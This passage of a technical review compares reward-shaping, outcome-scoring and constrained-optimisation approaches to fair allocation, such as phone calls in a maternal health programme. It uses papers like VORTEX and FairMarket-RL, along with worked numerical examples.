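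The second test used matrix games, small two-player games with four outcomes each, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-3 had to find the outcomes that satisfied a named principle without seeing any examples. Two of the principles were about fairness. Equality requires both players to receive the same amount, and Rawlsian fairness picks the outcome in which the worse-off player gets the most. Across all principles, GPT-3's labels were right only 61% of the time, but the agents reached 88%, because an agent needed only one correct outcome, whereas a label counted as wrong if it included any incorrect one. The agents were always right on equality and right 75% of the time on Rawlsian fairness, which GPT-3 had defined only partly correctly.

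Rawlsian fairness and equality can select different outcomes. In the game of Chicken that Kwon and colleagues used, the players can receive (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) or (0, 0). Rawlsian fairness selects only (2, 2). Equality also accepts (0, 0), so an agent that always left both players with nothing would count as perfectly accurate. Someone still has to choose the principle, even if the language model applies it correctly.

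These results are more convincing than most in this field for two reasons. The researchers knew the correct label for each outcome, so they could check the language model's labels separately from the agents' behaviour. They also ran a small study in which ten people chose a negotiating style, such as "polite" or "stubborn", and later rated the agents. Agents trained for the chosen style averaged 3.7 out of 5, and agents trained for its opposite averaged 1.6.

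Language models now often provide rewards for training other language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists them as one of three main sources of reward, along with models trained on labelled preferences and rules that a program can check.

### FairMarket-RL

Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025), in *FairMarket-RL*, apply outcome scoring to markets in which people trade directly with one another, such as households selling solar power to their neighbours. After each round of trading, a language model reads a summary of prices, sales, profits and unmet demand. It returns two scores between 0 and 1, one for fairness to the buyer and one for fairness between sellers. Each seller's reward is

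profit (less penalties) + λ₁ w₁ × buyer score + λ₂ w₂ × seller score × own share of units sold.

The penalties are for unmet demand and unsold stock. The weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed, while λ₁ and λ₂ rise during training so that the agents learn to trade profitably before fairness counts in full. The paper describes this schedule inconsistently. In one place λ₁ climbs from 0 to 1 over the first 4,000 of 20,000 rounds, and in another it only begins to rise at around round 2,000. The last term is a bonus for fairness between sellers, but a seller's part of it grows as that seller outsells its competitor.

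The test had two sellers and one buyer. Over the last 2,000 rounds, the score for fairness to the buyer averaged 0.88, and the score for fairness between sellers averaged 0.87. When the researchers trained the agents on profit alone, the scores levelled off between 0.35 and 0.40.

The same language model supplies both the reward and the reported scores. The agents learned to earn high scores from this judge, but those scores are evidence of a fairer market only if they track fairness. The paper doesn't compare them with human ratings, a formula or a second model. If the judge gave high marks whenever both sellers charged the same price, the sellers could learn to match each other at a high price. The training reward and the published result would then both improve while the buyer paid more.

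The paper has some evidence of a real change that doesn't come from the judge. Without the fairness scores, the second seller earned about 35% more than the first, but the two sellers' rewards converged when the scores were added. However, the second seller starts with about a fifth more stock on average, so equal profits aren't obviously fair.

The demand figure should have been the best independent evidence, but it doesn't fit the published set-up. The sellers reportedly met the buyer's full demand in 92.1% of the last rounds, compared with demand fulfilment of about 70% without the scores. One seller starts with 8 to 25 units, the other with 10 to 30, and the buyer wants 20 to 50. If every number in each range is equally likely, the sellers together have enough stock in only about 56% of rounds. Elsewhere the paper refers to the share of demand met, but on the same assumption that share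 could not average more than about 90% under any policy.

A larger follow-up, *Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025), defines its scores more clearly. One score is 1 when households meet all their demand by trading with each other and 0 when all of it comes from the grid. Another is 1 when every seller sells the same quantity. But scores this simple don't need a language model. Dividing the electricity traded locally by total demand takes one line of code, uses almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. A language model is more useful for goals such as politeness, which have no known formula.

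### Choosing between the designs

The choice of design also affects which solvers will work. A Whittle index solver needs a reward for each person and state, which an added reward or a whole reward can supply. It can't directly use a grade for the whole outcome, so Kwon and colleagues and Jadhav and colleagues use algorithms that learn by trial and error. An organisation can keep its solver if it uses the grades only to choose among finished policies, as the Social Choice Language Model does.

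| Design | What protects the old objective | What people can read and audit | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added reward (Xiong and Tambe) | The base reward stays in the sum, though a large bonus can outweigh it | The bonus for each feature, with utility and coverage after every round | One reward proposal, one solver run and one simulation per round |
| Whole reward (Behari and colleagues) | Only the weight that the language model gives to everyone's engagement | One line of code and each group's share of engagement | Four trained and simulated policies per request |
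| Outcome scores used in training (Jadhav and colleagues) | Profit stays in the sum, beside fairness bonuses with weights that engineers set | The scores, but no fixed rule behind them | One language model call per training round, or about 20,000 in the small test |

The added reward is the safest of the three options for an organisation that has a working solver and still believes in its current objective. Writing the whole reward makes more sense when no existing objective is worth keeping. Outcome scores suit goals that people can recognise but not define, provided that someone other than the judge checks the results.

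Newer language models should choose features better than the first Gemini Pro did and define Rawlsian fairness better than GPT-3 did. The FairMarket-RL paper doesn't name its language model, so it's unclear how much a newer one might improve the method. But a better model still can't detect that total engagement has halved if it is given only group shares, and high scores from a better judge would still need checking against something else.

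## Can an added reward express a fairness preference at all?

An added reward protects the old objective better than the alternatives do, but that matters little if no added reward leads to the allocation the manager wants. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied added rewards mostly as a way to help an algorithm learn faster without changing the policy it ends up with. Their best-known theorem describes rewards that leave this final policy unchanged, so those rewards cannot express a preference for a fairer one.

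### Rewards that leave the policy alone

Badly chosen extra rewards can ruin a policy. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their report, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, a step in the right direction gives an extra 3, and reaching the goal gives 100, so the program gets more reward by circling for ever than by reaching the goal.

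Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of extra reward that avoids this. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from state s to state s', add

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor (β in the formula for ARMMAN's problem). A move to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and the move back costs about as much. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

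[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy because they all start from the same state. Adding the same number to every policy's total cannot change how the policies rank, so the same policy is still the best.

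Conversely, potential-based shaping is the only extra reward on individual moves that preserves the best policies in every problem, apart from rescaling the reward (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). A manager who asks for more calls to low-income mothers wants the best policy to change, so her request needs a reward outside this class, and the guarantee for the old objective doesn't cover that reward.

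The guarantee is useful when the source of the extra reward is unreliable. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potential from a model that interprets images as well as text, for tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal. Neither errors in the model's judgements nor revisions to them during training change which policy is best, so a bad potential only wastes training time. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003, as Bahrpeyma summarises, that for a common learning algorithm, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the starting estimates of how good each state is. Better starting estimates would help SAHELI's solver little, because it does not learn by trial and error.

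In programmes with an end date, the sum after T weeks still contains γ^T Φ(s_T), which depends on the final state the policy reaches. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that maximising the new total is then a different problem from maximising the old one. Setting the potential of every final state to zero restores the guarantee.

The bonus in VORTEX's main formula, which has no effect because it doesn't depend on who gets a call, is also potential-based. If the bonuses add up to c every week, their total equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. A bonus for each call to a low-income mother is not potential-based.

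### From a distance to a bonus

Theorem 3 in VORTEX is meant to turn the manager's wish about coverage shares into a bonus that the solver can use. It starts from the weighted sum of the two goals, λU(π) − (1 − λ)C(π). For any f-divergence, the distance between the actual shares D_π and the wished-for shares D_wish is

C(π) = Σ_z D_wish(z) · f( D_π(z) / D_wish(z) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The argument in the appendix of the preprint has three steps.

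1. If the share of group z rises by a small amount, C changes by that amount times f'(D_π(z)/D_wish(z)), where f' is the slope of f.
2. One call changes a share by 1/(BT), where B is the number of calls per round and T is the number of rounds.
3. A call to group z therefore changes the weighted sum by −(1 − λ)/(BT) times the slope, on top of its effect on U. Dividing by λ converts this into units of base reward.

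The result is a bonus for each call to a person with features z:

R_h(z) = −((1 − λ)/(λBT)) · f'( D_π(z) / D_wish(z) ).

The slope is larger for groups that already have more than their wished-for share, so the minus sign gives those groups a lower bonus. Xiong and Tambe omit the minus sign in the main text. Taken literally, that version would give the largest bonus for calls to the people who already get too many. The omission did not affect their experiments, because the language model chose the bonuses and the prompt specified which group should get a positive bonus.

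The more serious limitation is in the first step, which uses the slope at the current allocation. In the small case with 100 calls, suppose the wish is 30% for group L. Take f(x) = (x − 1)², which has no kink at the point where the shares match, and set λ = 1/8. The weighted sum is then highest when L gets 15 calls, halfway between the old plan and the wish. If L's current share is x, the formula gives calls to L the following advantage over calls to H:

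(2/3) · (0.3 − x).

This is 0.2 when L gets no calls, 0.1 when it gets 15, zero when it gets 30, and about −0.47 when it gets all 100. Xiong and Tambe call the weighted sum "equivalent" to a reward with a bonus, but the equivalence is only local, because the formula gives a different bonus once the solver responds and the shares change. They acknowledge that the bonus depends on the current shares, and in VORTEX the language model revises it every round.

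### The jump at 0.1

A small change in the bonus can make the solver move every call from one group to the other. In the small case, a call to H adds 0.5 and a call to L adds 0.4 plus the bonus b. All 100 calls go to H if b is below 0.1, and to L if b is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, every split earns the same total, so an incidental detail such as the order of names in the file decides who gets a call. No fixed bonus for group L selects a 50/50 split, or the 15 calls that maximise the weighted sum.

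Revising the bonus with the formula doesn't help by itself. If the list starts with only H on it, the formula gives an advantage of 0.2, and the solver sends every call to L. The formula then gives −0.47, and the solver sends every call back to H. The best plan's advantage is 0.1, but at that value the plan scores no higher than any other.

The jump is also a problem for the theorem that VORTEX's loop converges to a Pareto optimal policy, because the proof treats the outcome as a smooth function of the bonus. In the small case, the outcome is constant on either side of the jump. Small changes to a bonus of 0.2 therefore have no effect, so the proof would treat that bonus as a stationary point. But the resulting plan gives every call to L, which lowers base utility from 50 to 40 and leaves the shares further from the 30% wish than at the start.

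A programme could still reach 50/50 by giving a bonus of 0.11 to fifty named members of L. Their calls would be worth 0.51, so they would come first, and H would get the other fifty calls. But whoever wrote that reward would already have chosen the fifty people, and the solver would only reproduce that choice.

Gains vary more within real groups, so the shift in calls is more gradual. Suppose the gains in H are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and those in L between 0.3 and 0.5, with the same averages as before. Even without a bonus, some members of L now gain more from a call than some members of H. Each 0.01 added to the bonus moves two or three more calls from H to L, until the bonus reaches 0.3.

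| Bonus per call to L | Calls to L, identical gains | Base utility | Calls to L, varied gains | Base utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 51.25 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 51.2 |
| 0.1 | any number | 40 to 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 40 | 75 | 46.25 |

When people's gains vary, a fixed bonus can select any split. Moving the first few calls barely reduces base utility, because the solver swaps people whose gains are almost equal. Reaching 30 calls reduces base utility by only 0.05, and reaching 50 reduces it by 1.25.

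How smooth the response is therefore depends on the population. Coverage could overshoot in VORTEX's health test because the test had only eight types of mothers. ARMMAN's 40 clusters would have given a smoother response, and richer estimates for each mother would make it smoother still.

### What a weighted sum can reach

VORTEX claims in Theorem 2 that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises the weighted sum λU − (1 − λ)C for some λ between 0 and 1. If so, a manager could find every trade-off worth considering by varying λ. But each direction of the theorem needs a condition that the statement leaves out.

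A policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal if λ is strictly between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 fairness has no weight, so the maximising policy may be the less fair of two with equal utility, and at λ = 0 it may be the less useful of two that are equally fair.

The other half can fail in a way that hides good options. Suppose a programme has only three possible plans.

| Plan | Base utility | Distance from the wish |
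|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.3 |
| B | 48 | 0.2 |
| C | 47 | 0 |

Plan B is Pareto optimal, since A is less fair and C is less useful, but no weights give it the highest score. Moving from A to B loses 2 units of utility and reduces the distance by 0.1, which is 20 units of utility per unit of distance. Moving from B to C loses 1 unit and reduces the distance by 0.2, which is only 5 per unit. So if distance is weighted heavily enough for B to match A, C scores higher than both.

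Randomised policies remove this problem. If the programme draws lots to follow A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, its expected utility is 49 and its distance from the wish, measured on expected shares, is at most 0.2. This mixture beats B, so B is no longer Pareto optimal.

The same reasoning works in general. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy by its occupancy, meaning how often it takes each action in each state. The attainable occupancies form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also attainable. Base utility is a weighted sum of occupancies, and so is each coverage share if the total number of calls is fixed. Every f-divergence is convex in the shares. Under these conditions, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. Xiong and Tambe's proof of Theorem 2 relies on convexity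 without stating it, although they assume it in a later lemma.

However, drawing lots is an odd way to be fair. If a one-week programme gives all its calls to L with probability 0.3 and otherwise gives them all to H, L's expected coverage share is 30%, but either list leaves one group out completely. A fifty-week programme could call L in 15 weeks and H in the other 35, which would be easier to defend. A Whittle index solver returns one ranking for each combination of states, so it neither draws lots nor alternates unless someone adds the mixing.

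### Goals that no fixed reward expresses

A standard reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which goals such a reward can express. One type of goal they consider is a set of acceptable policies, where the reward should make every policy in the set optimal and all others suboptimal.

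Turn-taking is a simple goal that fails this test. Suppose a programme can favour village A or village B in the dry season, and again in the rainy season. The manager is happy as long as each village gets one season. A reward for the dry season and a reward for the rainy season add up, so "A then B" and "B then A" can both be optimal only if the two villages tie in each season. But then "A then A" and "B then B" are optimal as well. (This is a version of an example that Abel and colleagues give with two states and two actions.)

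Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small problems, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. More goals could be expressed when they required only that the acceptable policies be close to optimal and better than the rest. This looser standard suits soft constraints, because a manager who asks for "somewhat more" rarely insists that all good outcomes be exactly equally good.

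They also give an algorithm that finds a matching reward or determines that none exists. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but this doesn't help ARMMAN, because the number of combined states doubles with each additional mother and the manager would first have to list the policies she finds acceptable. Another theorem shows that even if a goal can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. When a programme expands, a bonus that suits one region may therefore need replacing in the next.

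Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied goals that combine several rewards, such as one for each group. They required the combined reward to put all policies in the right order, from worst to best. They proved that a single Markov reward can do this only if the goal is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out several familiar ideas of fairness:

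- Putting one group strictly first and considering the other only to break ties.
- Making the worst-off group as well off as possible.
- Reaching a minimum for one group and then maximising the total.
- Meeting as many separate minimums as possible.

In the small case, the goal of helping the worse-off group leads to about 44 calls for group H and 56 for group L, which gives each group a total gain of about 22. No bonus for group L reliably produces this split, for the same reason that none produces a 50/50 split.

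Requiring a reward to order all policies correctly is strict. Skalse and Abate note that some reward can always make a single chosen policy optimal, as long as that policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time. They prefer the strict requirement because real algorithms rarely find the exact optimum, so the order of the other policies matters too. This applies to Whittle index solvers, which are approximate. But a manager who can inspect the resulting list before using it needs only one good list, and their theorem doesn't rule out a bonus that produces one.

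### Letting the reward change between rounds

Distance from a desired distribution is a convex function of occupancy, and Zahavy and colleagues studied goals of this kind. They show that for some convex goals, no fixed reward has exactly the desired policies as its optimal ones. Every fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but some goals, such as visiting all states equally often, can require a policy that randomises. Knowing the ideal reward for each state and action does not help, just as knowing the figure of 0.1 does not help in the small case.

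Their remedy is to vary the reward and average the resulting policies. In one version, the program starts each round by computing the slope of the goal at the average of all occupancies so far, and uses it to set the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises that reward. Under suitable conditions, the value of the average after K rounds is within about 1/√K of the best achievable.

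In the small case, the program would apply the formula (2/3)(0.3 − x) to L's average share over all rounds, including the original list as round 1. L gets every call in round 2, which raises its average to 50%. H gets every call from round 3 to round 7, which lowers L's average to 14%. L next gets the calls in rounds 8 and 15. No single round is close to the best plan, but L's average share settles at 15%, as it should.

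VORTEX also revises its bonus between rounds, but it returns only the last policy. In this example it could return either extreme, depending on when it stopped. Keeping all the policies and rotating among them would be a small change to the code, but the health workers would have to accept lists that differ sharply from week to week, and a programme that runs only once would have to pick one policy at random.

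### Fairness that depends on the past

Coverage over a whole programme can look fair even when the timing was unfair. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for the next two. The other sends 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Each country receives 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B waits two months for its first delivery. VORTEX's coverage share, which counts calls over the whole run, would be the same for both plans.

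Alamdari and colleagues distinguish fairness at the end of a process from fairness at regular intervals, at every moment, or at chosen points such as after each million doses. In all these cases, the right action can depend on who has received what so far. A Markov reward can't depend on that history unless the state includes it.

Adding the missing history to the state solves this problem. A planner who hands out doughnuts to three children can keep a count for each child, and a reward based on the counts is then an ordinary Markov reward. Alamdari and colleagues prove exactly when a finite memory is enough. The measure of how well each person has done must take finitely many values, and for each value, a machine with finitely many states must be able to recognise the histories that lead to it. A count meets this condition if the programme has a fixed length, but not if the count can grow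 forever.

Memory makes learning harder, because the algorithm has to learn what to do for every combination of counts. Alamdari and colleagues make it easier by reusing experience. After each real step, their algorithm also calculates the reward it would have received if the counts had been different, and learns from those hypothetical steps too. In a simulated doughnut shop with five customers and 100 steps, this led to fairer allocations than the other learning methods they tried.

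Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose forgetting instead. For each person they keep a running total that fades,

Z_t = γ_p Z_(t−1) + u_t,

where u_t is what the person receives at step t and γ_p is a number below 1. If u_t never exceeds u_max, the total never exceeds u_max/(1 − γ_p), however long the process runs. With γ_p = 0.9, an allocation loses half its weight after about 6.6 steps. With γ_p = 0.99, this takes about 69 steps.

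In one experiment, programs handed out two items at each step to a group of ten people, two of whom were much easier to benefit than the rest. A program with a full memory learned fair policies when the process lasted up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a program without memory, while programs with a fading memory still kept inequality low. The best rate of fading depended on the goal. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's totals together, but helping the worst-off person required 0.99.

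Kumar and Yeoh call their fairness reward "potential-based", which could mislead a reader who knows the theorem of Ng and colleagues. At each step the program receives a reward equal to the change in welfare, W(Z_t) − W(Z_(t−1)). Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final welfare minus the initial welfare. The reward influences the policy because the process ends and Kumar and Yeoh do not set the final potential to zero. If they did, the reward would not change which policy is best.

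The computational case for forgetting is weak for a programme like ARMMAN's, because a mother can receive at most 50 calls in 50 weeks, so her count stays small. But with full memory, a rule that equalised totals would put all newly enrolled women, who have had no calls, ahead of mothers who had been listening for months. Kumar and Yeoh make the same point with a latecomer who gets everything until he has caught up. Fading memory reduces this problem but also weakens old claims. If a call's weight is multiplied by 0.9 each week, after a year it is less than half a percent of what it was, so a group that went without calls that long ago has almost no claim to extra calls now.

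### Matching the wish to the reward

A fixed added reward can express many of the requests that managers make, at least roughly. The table sorts some examples by what they need.

| Wish | Does a fixed added reward fit? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Count a low-income mother's listening 1.2 times as much | Yes, exactly | Nothing |
| Give somewhat more calls to low-income mothers | Usually, if gains vary within groups | Simulation to find the size of the bonus |
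| Give 30% of calls to a group whose members all gain the same | No | A reward that changes as the share moves, and policies averaged over rounds or weeks |
| Make the worst-off group as well off as possible | Not in general | Weights that shift towards whichever group is behind |
| Let two villages take turns | No | A record of whose turn came last |
| Don't leave any mother without a call for three months | No | A count of weeks since each mother's last call |
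| Keep the shares equal at the end of every month | No | A running count for each group, reset monthly |

Memory is easier to add for individuals than for groups. A count of weeks since a mother's last call fits inside the small problem that Whittle's method solves for each mother separately. SAHELI's sleeping states were already a memory of this kind. A running count for a whole group doesn't fit, because each mother's bonus would depend on the calls all the others had received. The programme could approximate it by recalculating the group's bonus every week and holding it fixed while the solver runs. The solver wouldn't need to change, but each week's plan wouldn't account for how its calls affect the next week's bonus.

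## Which guarantees of a formal constraint are lost, and which remain?

In the small case with 100 calls, a manager who wants at least 50 of them to go to group L can state this as a formal constraint or ask for an added reward with a similar effect. The two are closely related, because every constraint has a weight, called its Lagrange multiplier, and a bonus for each call to L works like that weight. But a solver given only the weight can miss the 50-call minimum completely.

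### The price of a limit

Problems like ARMMAN's, with states, actions and chance transitions, are Markov decision processes. A *constrained decision process* also has limits on some expected totals. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, define it as the problem of maximising

V₀(π), subject to V_i(π) ≥ c_i for i = 1, …, m.

V₀(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Each V_i(π) is the expected total of another quantity, such as calls to low-income mothers, and must be at least c_i.

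The *Lagrangian* replaces each limit with a price λ_i ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + Σ_i λ_i (V_i(π) − c_i).

An unmodified solver can maximise this objective for any fixed λ, because λ_i is a bonus for each unit of V_i and −λ_i c_i is the same for every policy. Let d(λ) be the objective's maximum value. It is never below the constrained optimum, since a policy that meets the limits earns V₀ plus a non-negative term. *Strong duality* holds if the minimum of d(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 equals the constrained optimum.

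Paternain and colleagues prove strong duality when the rewards are bounded, the planner can randomise, and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof mixes policies. If one policy is best under a strict limit and another is best under a loose one, a half-and-half mixture meets the limit midway between the two limits and earns the average of their rewards. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, which together with Slater's condition implies strong duality.

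In the small case, let x be the number of calls to L. Base utility is 50 − 0.1x, so the best plan with at least 50 calls to L gives it exactly 50 and earns 45. The Lagrangian is

50 − 0.1x + λ(x − 50).

If λ is below 0.1, the solver chooses x = 0 and gets 50 − 50λ. If λ is above 0.1, it chooses x = 100 and gets 40 + 50λ. Both expressions equal 45 at λ = 0.1, and 45 is the lowest value of d, so strong duality holds. This multiplier is also the utility lost by tightening the limit by one call, since requiring a 51st call to L would lower utility by 0.1.

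A language model that wrote a bonus of 0.1 would therefore have chosen exactly the right bonus. But with that bonus every split scores the same, so it gives the value of the best plan without identifying the plan. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why this is common. A fixed reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. So if the constrained problem has only randomised optimal policies, the right bonus must make several policies tie, and some of these break the limit.

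*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a patrolling agent. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at its base, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. Suppose each step at the base earns a reward of 1 and each step in a region earns a reward equal to that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base every second step, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent never leaves that region. If both weights equal 1, all behaviors earn the same reward.

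Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weight on each constrained quantity while the programme runs. The weight rises when the quantity falls short of its limit and falls when there is a surplus, so it tracks the accumulated shortfall. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the limits, and that the average reward is close to the best possible if the adjustments are small.

Suppose the small programme repeats every week. The bonus starts at zero, rises by 0.04 after a week in which L gets no calls, and falls by 0.04 after a week in which L gets them all. H gets every call for the first three weeks. The bonus then reaches 0.12, so L gets every call in week 4, and the groups alternate after that. L's average approaches 50 calls a week, but L never gets exactly 50 in a single week, so the manager could not maintain that average by stopping the adjustments and keeping the current policy.

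### What a stated limit adds

An auditor can check a requirement of at least 50 calls to L by counting the calls. With only a bonus of 0.12, she can confirm that the program added it, but no number of calls would show that something had gone wrong.

A constraint also exposes impossible demands, such as at least 60 of the 100 calls to L and at least 60 to H. A solver given both limits can report the conflict. If a language model instead writes equal bonuses for the two groups, the bonuses cancel out and the solver returns the original list, with no calls to L and no warning. Adjustable multipliers would reveal the conflict more slowly. The two groups together fall 20 calls short every week, so the sum of their multipliers keeps rising. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend watching for a multiplier that keeps growing, because this often means that the constraint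 can't be satisfied.

The third advantage of a limit is that it guarantees the same thing when the data change. With a bonus of 0.12, a call to L is worth 0.52 against 0.50 for a call to H, so L gets all 100 calls. If next year's estimates put the gain in L at 0.37 instead of 0.40, a call to L is worth only 0.49, and H gets all 100. The constraint gives L 50 calls in both years without anyone rewriting the request, although the utility lost to it rises from 5 to 6.5 units and its multiplier from 0.10 to 0.13.

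The drift is smaller when gains vary within groups. With the spread of gains used earlier, a bonus of 0.12 gives L 55 calls in the first year and 47 or 48 in the second. That drop would be acceptable for a loose preference, but it would violate a guarantee of 50 calls.

These advantages are weaker in a real restless bandit than in a one-week example. A programme can always enforce a quota on calls, because it controls the calls. It could give 50 places to the members of L with the highest Whittle indices and fill the rest from the whole list, although this might not be the best plan over several weeks. A limit on outcomes, such as a minimum rate of listening among low-income mothers, is harder to guarantee. A plan that meets it in the model may miss it in the field, because the model's probabilities are estimates. Requiring the limit to hold for every plausible set of probabilities is safer,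 but then strong duality can fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case in which even the best Lagrange multiplier leaves a duality gap, which closes when the set of plausible models shrinks to one.

The minimum fractions of Wang and colleagues are also weaker than they look, because they hold only over the long run. The algorithm first lets the budget hold only on average, which makes the problem small enough to solve with a linear programme. It then ranks each arm by how often the solution acts on an arm in its current state, and pulls only as many arms as the true budget allows, so the budget holds in every round. Wang and colleagues also assume that some policy meets all the minimums.

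### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that deep learning researchers should not replace non-negotiable requirements with penalties of a fixed size. They write about training neural networks, but their three reasons mostly apply to reinforcement learning rewards too, because a fixed penalty is an added reward with the opposite sign.

The first is that there may be no fixed penalty that gives the right answer. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. This curve is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is further below the limit than necessary and makes cos x as large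 as possible. If c is 1, the two ends tie. No value of c, including the correct Lagrange multiplier, gives x = arcsin ε.

The bonus in the small case has a similar jump at 0.1, but strong duality makes the failure less severe. When the bonus is set to the right size, the plan with 50 calls to L at least ties for best, and someone who knows the target can choose it.

Their second reason is that a suitable penalty is hard to find. A penalty sets how much of one goal to trade for another but not the level of either, so researchers have to find it by trial and error, training a model each time. In one example, it took seven full training runs to find a penalty that left a neural network with about half of its connections. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude,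 and none came within a percentage point of the target. They then adjusted the multiplier automatically during training, trying the same 20 values as its step size, and 15 of them reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest while still meeting the limit. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

This matters less for allocating calls, because running a solver is much cheaper than training a large network.

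The third reason, accountability, is the most important here. Changing "at least 50" to "at least 40" visibly relaxes the requirement, but lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning. In VORTEX, the language model may revise the bonuses every round. If it cut the bonus for L from 0.12 to 0.09 in the small case, L would lose all its calls, but someone who read only the rewards would see just a small change in one number.

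### When softness is worth having

Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints only for non-negotiable requirements. For soft preferences without a clear threshold, they consider penalties more natural. VORTEX is meant for such preferences, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

Xiong and Tambe's point about conflicting limits also matters in practice. ARMMAN's health workers need a list every week, and they can't work out whom to phone from a message that two managers have made incompatible demands. But the conflict still exists even when a pair of bonuses hides it, and the managers should resolve it.

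Classical penalty methods, which penalise a plan only for breaking a limit, avoid much of this problem, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt them from their criticism. Suppose the small programme has a penalty of 0.2 for each call by which L falls short of 50. Each of the first 50 calls to L then avoids a penalty of 0.2 but gives up 0.1 in gain, while any further call only gives up 0.1. The best plan therefore gives L exactly 50 calls, as it would for any penalty above 0.1. It still does so if the gain in L falls to 0.37. If the gain falls to 0.25, each call to L gives up more than the penalty it avoids, so L gets none, as should happen with a soft limit when meeting it sacrifices too much.

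The penalty also works when the two demands are incompatible. If it applies to both groups, the best plan gives 60 calls to H and 40 to L, and the program can report that L is 20 short. A fixed bonus per call can't do this, because it would keep rewarding calls to L after L reached its target. But the penalty requires someone to state the target, which is the step VORTEX was designed to avoid.

### What survives under an added reward

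Limits that engineers built into the solver or its model of the mothers still hold after a bonus is added to the reward. A solver that searches only among plans with at most 400 calls a week will not return one with 401, however large the bonus. SAHELI's sleeping states would also keep preventing repeat calls. But if engineers discouraged something with a negative base reward instead, a large enough bonus can outweigh that penalty.

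If the solver is exact, three more guarantees follow from the fact that it maximises the sum of base utility and bonus.

The first is about direction. Let U be base utility and N the expected number of calls to L. Suppose policy 1 is best with a bonus of b₁ per call to L, and policy 2 is best with a larger bonus b₂. Then

U₁ + b₁N₁ ≥ U₂ + b₁N₂ and U₂ + b₂N₂ ≥ U₁ + b₂N₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (b₂ − b₁)(N₂ − N₁) ≥ 0. So raising one group's bonus while leaving the others alone never reduces that group's calls, but it may not increase them.

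The second guarantee is that the policy gives up no more base utility than its number of calls to L requires. If a policy is best with a bonus of b ≥ 0 for L, then any other policy with at least as many calls to L collects at least as much bonus, so its base utility can't be higher. The policy is therefore an exact solution under some minimum number of calls to L, but the manager learns that minimum only after solving. With a bonus of 0.12 in the small case, the solver finds the best plan with at least 100 calls to L, although nobody had asked for that minimum.

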